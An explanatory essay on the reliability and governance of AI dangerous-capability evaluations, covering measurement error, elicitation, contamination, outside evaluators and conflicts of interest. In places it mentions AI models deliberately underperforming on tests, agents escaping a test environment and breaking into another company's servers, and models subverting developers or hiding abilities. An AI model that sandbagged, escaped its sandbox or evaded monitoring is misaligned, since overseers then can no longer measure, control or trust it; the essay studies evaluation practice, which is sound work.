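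The human times are themselves uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through to the final figures, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages ignore, would raise horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them.

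The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the trend unchanged. It helps less with a safety commitment, which normally takes effect when measured capability reaches a set level.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A safety margin of "half the threshold" could represent a lot of progress or very little, depending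 on where the threshold is.

### When the tasks are a poor stand-in

More tasks and better statistics would reduce these errors, but they would not help if the tasks measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index with roughly equal scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

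Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, a gap of 17 points, although their index scores were nearly the same. No model met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. The exact gap may not generalise, because one organisation's work is a small sample and hand grading is partly subjective. But under a safety commitment that depended on the index, the two models would count as equally capable, even though one may be much closer to doing the work the commitment is about.

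An index can also hide differences among its component benchmarks. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, the order was reversed, with Fable 5.1 leading by 167 to 164. The software score is probably more relevant to a threshold about automating AI research.

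In its November update, METR included tasks that call for judgement, to get closer to real research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on work that can be checked automatically, such as code and mathematics. Most tests also consist of such work because it is easy to grade. METR has found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

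The size of the discrepancy depends on the comparison. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios shouldn't be read as METR's error, because Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence and the longer horizons are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements. But even a much smaller discrepancy would exceed any plausible safety margin.

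In all of these cases the benchmark overstated how capable models were at real work. For a dangerous capability, that would mean a false alarm, which is the less harmful mistake. But a benchmark can also understate capability, because a test of short, self-contained questions can miss a model's ability to guide someone through a long project.

### Weak elicitation

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The scaffold may mishandle the model's output, or the model may lack a tool it needs or reach its text limit before it finishes. METR uses practice tasks to find such problems, and afterwards checks whether the text limit was high enough. It keeps the practice tasks separate from the main test because otherwise its fixes could be tailored to the test questions, which would make the score too high.

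Refusals also make dangerous capabilities harder to measure. A model that declines to discuss pathogens scores near zero on a biology test, but that score is meaningless if a user can get around the refusals or remove them with further training. This is why Anthropic used model versions without safeguards in its trial.

Nobody can observe the elicitation gap directly. Evaluators learn of it when a better method raises the same model's score, and even then they don't know how much ability remains hidden. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for a specific task or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Some of these techniques are available to anyone who has the model. An attacker with a lot of time and one goal might apply them more thoroughly than an evaluator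 with two weeks and a long list of tests.

### Leaked questions and tests that every model passes

If test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers from memory instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this contamination. It raises scores, so it causes false alarms for safety commitments. It also gives developers an excuse to dismiss a genuine high score.

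Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 without the public tasks. METR concluded that the model's scores on those tasks were probably legitimate, even though such a drop is typical of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found that nearly all the difference came from a few of them in AI research. On four of these, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. These tasks require the model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is good at that in general, including on other tests. If the scores are legitimate, the drop shows how sensitive an estimate from a small sample can be, since a handful of tasks moved it by 40%.

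Saturation is the opposite problem, where a sound test has become too easy. Once the best models all score near the top, the test can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which places models in unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A model with twice the hacking ability would also get 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI reports a lower score for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at 72.6% compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so that test can still measure some improvement.

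*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. Writing new benchmarks only partly solves the problem, since 42.9% of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety commitments because an easy test can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model fails the test. The biology questions in Karnofsky's primer are an example.

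Few people who publish benchmark results report how uncertain those results are. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### What a safety margin can do

A simple model shows how these errors combine:

score = true capability − elicitation gap + noise

Noise is the part of the error that varies at random from one test to the next, for example because of which tasks were in it. The elicitation gap pulls the score down every time. Suppose the commitment has a threshold of 50, the gap is 5 points, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. (The scale is invented, and real capabilities have no such convenient unit.)

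A model whose true capability is 52, slightly over the threshold, will score 52 − 5 = 47 on average. It reaches 50 only if noise adds at least 3 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation, which happens 23% of the time. If safeguards are required at a score of 50, the test misses this dangerous model 77% of the time.

With a safety margin of 10, the safeguards are required from a score of 40. The test then misses the model only if the noise is below −7, which happens 4% of the time. The margin also causes more false alarms. A harmless model with a true capability of 40 scores 35 on average, and it will trigger the safeguards if the noise is +5 or more, which happens 11% of the time.

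| Safety margin | Safeguards required from | Dangerous model (52) missed | Harmless model (40) caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 77% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 45 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 40 | 4% | 11% |
| 15 | 35 | 0.1% | 50% |

The best margin depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Widening the margin from 10 to 15 catches about 4 more of every 100 dangerous models like this one, and puts unnecessary safeguards on about 39 more of every 100 harmless ones. If dangerous and harmless models are equally common, the wider margin is worthwhile when a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. But a developer that keeps applying safeguards it did not need will be tempted to loosen the rule.

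More testing doesn't always help. If random variation between tasks causes the noise, using four times as many tasks halves its standard deviation to 2. With no safety margin, the test would then miss the dangerous model 93% of the time instead of 77%, because only noise ever pushed its score up to 50. With a margin of 10, halving the noise almost eliminates both mistakes. The test misses the dangerous model about once in 4,000 times and wrongly flags the harmless one 0.6% of the time.

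The margin therefore has to cover the elicitation gap first and the noise second. To catch a model exactly at the threshold 95% of the time, it must be at least

gap + 1.645 × standard deviation = 5 + 1.645 × 4 ≈ 11.6

Developers can estimate the noise by repeating the test, but the gap between a model's average score and its true capability is largely guesswork. If the gap is 12 points instead of 5, a model with a true capability of 52 will score 40 on average, and a 10-point margin below a threshold of 50 will miss it half the time. If a commitment specifies a margin without explaining how the developer estimated the gap, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the margin is wide enough.

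### What zero successes prove

Suppose a model fails all 20 of its attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is no more than about 14%.

That is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 14%, ten independent attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success. Karnofsky's example threshold, described earlier, was a chance of perhaps more than 10% that a malicious person would succeed with the model's help. Even if every test attempt perfectly replicated a real one, ruling out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence would take 29 straight failures, and ruling out 1% would take 299.

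The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. Twenty failures at a single task may therefore be strong evidence about that task but weak evidence about others. Trials with people leave even more uncertainty. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and each group has nine members, a measured difference of zero between the groups is still compatible with a true uplift of about 25 points.

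This arithmetic is valid only if the model was trying. If it was deliberately underperforming, no number of failures would prove that it lacked the capability, so evaluators need separate evidence of effort. For GPT-5, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely.

It is much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one, because one fair success is enough. Ruling the capability out requires a claim about every prompt, tool and training method that anyone might use on the model, including those nobody has thought of yet. Evaluators can only test a few of these and argue that the rest would not make much difference.

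That argument was convincing for weak models but is less convincing for the best ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. None of those companies had to show that its model was dangerous before adding the safeguards.

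## Who measures the model and who rules on the result

Capability tests often leave a good deal of doubt, so somebody has to decide what to conclude from them. At the leading developers, the company's own employees make that decision. Outside evaluators now do some of the measuring, but they have almost no say in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Testing, deciding and overruling

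An AI developer does nearly all the work of measuring its own model, ruling on the result under its safety commitments, and reviewing that ruling. In a drink-driving case, by contrast, a laboratory measures the driver's blood alcohol, a court decides whether the driver broke the law, and a higher court can reverse the decision.

| Developer | Who runs the tests | Who makes the determination | Who can overrule it |
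|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff and some outside testers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy in force until February 2026 | The board, through its general authority over the company |
| OpenAI | Its own staff and some outside testers | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions |
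| Google DeepMind | Its own staff and some outside testers | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Google's senior management, through its general authority |

The rows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the safety frameworks that the two companies published in 2025.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first compare the model's results with performance levels that they set beforehand. Because a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached a threshold, they also consider other evidence, such as probing by human experts and tests by third parties. Whether the model has reached the threshold is then a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

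There is a good case for using judgement, since people using it noticed that the model behind Malawi's drought insurance assumed the wrong type of maize. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its holistic judgement. If the rule compared a score with a threshold, a critic could check the calculation for mistakes. Under the current rule, a critic can only weigh the evidence differently, usually with less of it than OpenAI has.

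Who rules on a capability threshold matters more as the assessment becomes more subjective. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In the update log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

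In 2025, OpenAI agreed with Microsoft that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. Developers can therefore accept an outside ruling when a business partner has money at stake, but their safety frameworks contain no similar arrangement.

### What outside evaluators see, and what they may publish

METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the best-known outside testing. Apollo specialises in testing whether models deceive or undermine their developers.

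Outside assessors' access to models has improved from a low starting point. In early 2025, METR got an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before release, according to a copy of its post on the Longterm Wiki. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions as well as release candidates. By June 2026, METR (2026) could test a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual guardrails, and read its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

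METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access matters because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and because the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A developer that invites evaluators only just before release may already have used a model above the threshold for months.

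Governments fund the two institutes. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Apollo charges the companies it tests. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from those companies and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

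An evaluator that takes no fee may still need permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, but readers can't check whether those teams changed anything. In the four-company pilot, METR went further and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

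The government institutes have also relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. They don't need an agreement once a developer publishes a model's weights. In 2025, CAISI released a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using weights that anyone could download.

Outside evaluators can also improve a test that they don't run. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them further on dangerous material to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 non-binding recommendations. One was to use biology training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, and OpenAI responded by adding procedures with deliberate errors. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, and METR judged that it had at least partially addressed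 the six most urgent.

### A second measurement of hacking ability

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute checked a developer's rating with its own test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes results on a cyber range, a simulated company network on which evaluators test hacking ability. The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

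The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. The test conditions favoured the models, though, because the institute had turned their safeguards off and nobody was defending the network. Turning safeguards off is normal when testing what a model can do, and a real attacker may also find an undefended network.

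However, a setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. This could have let them skip a step they would have failed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the network was still difficult. The institute could settle the question by correcting the error and rerunning the test.

The agreement is good evidence for OpenAI's rating, but OpenAI had no reason to resist the institute's finding because it had already given its models the rating that creates the most work for it. A disagreement would reveal more about the system. If a developer said its model was below a threshold and an institute found it was above, the developer's determination would stand under a voluntary framework unless its own leaders or board changed it.

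### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a developer's employees, who know which tests went badly and which records are worth asking for. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely employees can talk to evaluators.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes the roles of three safety staff members whom OpenAI had dismissed. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

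OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't specify them or link the dismissals to METR. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint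 letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and it denies that they leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge between them without knowing what the rules were and what each person shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes from the dismissals that when something goes wrong at an AI company, the public currently finds out only what the company chooses to disclose.

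Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has a reason to tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule on what its staff may tell an evaluator, without revealing anything about the three.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and five weeks after the researchers published their letter, it invited METR and three other organisations to work inside the company.

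### OpenAI's embedded assessments

The invitation followed a larger commitment that the leaders of several AI companies made in September 2026. They promised embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators would get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended running these assessments continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

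On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
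| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within the agreed access; a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring may follow |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a public report and a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

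These projects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice if they misbehaved. None directly measures whether a model has reached a biological or cyber threshold, but they still matter for capability scores, because a score means little if the model was hiding its ability.

Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each person on the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

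Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. This is better than having nobody to appeal to, but OpenAI still makes the final decision on access.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods, and disclosure periods before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles already asked assessors to allow time to fix findings before publishing them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats such flaws separately from most problems with a model's behaviour, and promises developers advance notice where this is reasonably likely to reduce harm. A fixed time limit on any delay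 is important because the model may be released before the finding is published.

The assessors control what their reports conclude, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

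Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is probably the most serious restriction for a capability commitment, because the models most likely to cross a new threshold are the ones that nobody outside the company has used yet. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so the people who oversee OpenAI's determinations will see evidence that the public does not.

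Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was one of the critics who compared the programme with the promise. She told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to volunteer bad news under that rule after the dismissals.

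OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of the commitment Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September.

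The limits were already affecting the work by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. If Apollo reports that it could not tell, OpenAI should not treat that as a finding of no problems.

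### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has brought in outsiders after its staff have written their conclusions. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion.

The policy also involves the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to Anthropic's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the Trust regularly.

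When review is voluntary, a company can avoid review of the reports it is least sure of and pick lenient reviewers. The Trust's powers now let it prevent both, if it is willing to use them and knows enough to recognise a weak reviewer.

Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and the power to request a review does not let the Trust overturn a determination. If Anthropic's tests failed to draw out a model's full ability, a reviewer who sees only the report may find the reasoning sound and miss the problem. The Trust would get more from its new powers if it asked reviewers to repeat at least one important test.

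### What the law requires

The European Union's rules come closest to making outside testing compulsory. Under the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, as well as testing the models themselves. A company can skip the outside tests only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

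California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in 2027, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports and does not require outside testing.

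OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements, but under the framework OpenAI still makes the determination itself. Even where the European Code requires an outside evaluator, the developer chooses which one.

### Credit ratings and the problem of who pays

Bond markets have long had this arrangement. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally bought the ratings, but since the 1970s the bond's issuer has usually paid for them. An issuer that expects a poor rating from one agency can hire another, so an agency that is stricter than its rivals risks losing customers.

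The consequences became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the conflict of interest was only part of the cause. But an agency that has reason to please its customers is less likely to look for faults in a model that produces the ratings they want.

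Errors are harder to detect in AI evaluations than in credit ratings. A bond default exposes a bad rating, and agencies rate so many bonds that investors can compile a track record. If an evaluation wrongly rules out a model's ability to help build biological weapons, the error may stay hidden for years or come to light only through a catastrophe.

Rules about individual conflicts of interest help, but they have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A standard could close these gaps with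 longer cooling-off periods and fuller disclosure. It would be harder to address his objection that evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to judge the current one leniently.

Pooled funding would stop evaluators' fees from depending on their findings. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and an independent body would pay the evaluators from it. In a related proposal, a regulator would assign the evaluator. After the financial crisis, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study an assignment system for some credit ratings, but the commission never adopted one.

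The best evidence that such changes can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other people repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors were also paid more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report an over-limit reading as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

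The researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pool or the random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. AI evaluation would probably need all of them. For repeat measurements, the developer would have to keep the exact model version and tools that the first evaluator used and let a second evaluator use them.

Pooling money also does not give evaluators access to models. METR already takes no fees from developers, yet OpenAI could decide what METR saw of GPT-5.6 Sol and whether it could publish. For a pool to make evaluators independent, the law or a contract would have to guarantee them a minimum level of access that does not depend on their last report. Assigning evaluators is also difficult because few organisations can do this work. If only three are qualified to test for a particular danger and two of them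 have ties to the developer, the regulator has no real choice. A government institute could fill some of the gap, but it would need enough staff and computing power to keep up.

Researchers have also proposed assurance levels, which grade an evaluation by how much access and information the evaluator had. At the lower levels, evaluators mostly send the model questions and read its answers. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information from the developer. The levels don't remove any conflict of interest, but readers can use them to judge how much to trust a result. They would be most useful as part of the commitment itself. For example, a framework could accept a rule-out finding only from a high-level evaluation. A developer that gave an evaluator one week with an early version of a model could not then rely on the result to avoid the safeguards.

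## How a developer can lower or select the score

Even when outsiders write the questions, the developer usually decides which version of the model they test, with what tools, for how long and when. It also decides which of its own results to publish. These choices let it change the reported score without the model's cooperation. A developer gains from a lower score under a safety commitment but from a higher one on a public leaderboard. The best-documented cases of developers influencing scores come from leaderboards, because outsiders can compare the model that was entered with the one that was released.

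| What the developer does | Can it happen by accident? | What trace does it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Elicits weakly, for example without good prompts or tools | Easily | Someone else gets a higher score from the same model |
| Tests an earlier version than the one it releases | Easily, because teams keep changing a model until launch | The version in the test records differs from the released one |
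| Allows too little time | Easily, under a launch deadline | The dates of access, if anyone publishes them |
| Suppresses an ability only where the tests look | Sometimes, if safety training uses questions like those in the test | The ability returns on unfamiliar questions or after a little more training |
| Publishes only the convenient results | Less easily, though a team can talk itself into discarding a run | Records of the other runs, which outsiders rarely see |
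| Tests late | Easily | The dates of training, internal use and testing |

In most of these rows, carelessness makes a model look less capable than it is. An honest but hurried developer will therefore tend to place its model below the threshold by mistake, which is also the result that places the fewest demands on the developer.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortcomings. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy that named them. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, where the model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best one. Finally, the policy had promised that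 tests would give warning while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up away from danger, but in one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer.

The lack of best-of-N sampling could have mattered most. A user who can recognise a correct answer can make many attempts and keep the best, so a test that allows only one attempt can greatly understate the danger.

Anthropic said that the three-day delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, that it had disclosed in an internal report that the techniques were missing, and that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It had relied on rough predictions because it could not predict a buffer confidently with its methods. It judged that none of the four shortcomings had made its models meaningfully less safe.

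These look like honest mistakes. Nobody gains much from a three-day delay, and outsiders would probably not have learned of the missing techniques if Anthropic had kept quiet. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic responded in part by changing the policy to fit what it had done. For example, it extended the testing interval from three months to six. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. The longer interval allows more careful tests, but a model can also go much further past a threshold before anyone checks.

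### Less time, and an earlier version

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder adds that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests, which involve training a model further on specialised data, only on older and less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

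The newspaper also reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, versions saved during development, and then kept improving the model before release. In the extract that Goldbach (2025) reposted, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff calls this "bad practice". OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models, that automation had made testing more efficient, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Outsiders could check the claim that the versions were basically identical by running the same tests on both, but only if OpenAI kept the checkpoints and gave them access.

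The complaint about haste echoed an earlier one about OpenAI's compressed testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* takes its title from an insider's verdict on that testing.

Outside testers have also often had little time, both at OpenAI and at other developers. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked a sample of them. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in mid-2025. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations.

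eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released a model in September 2026 without giving the UK institute access beforehand. The institute could still find problems after the release, but users already had the model by then.

Starting tests earlier gives testers more time but makes it harder to test the right version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before its release, so a tester who starts early may examine a model quite different from the one released. The obvious compromise is to do the slow work on an early version and then repeat a short set of the most informative tests on the final one. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, so access to final versions has improved in at least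 one case.

### Hiding an ability from the test

A developer can lower its model's score by training it to fail or refuse questions that resemble a well-known biology test, while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. A user who phrases the question differently can still get a useful answer. This can happen without intent to deceive, because developers have good reasons to train models to refuse dangerous requests and may use examples close to the test. A developer can get much the same effect by reporting only results with safeguards on.

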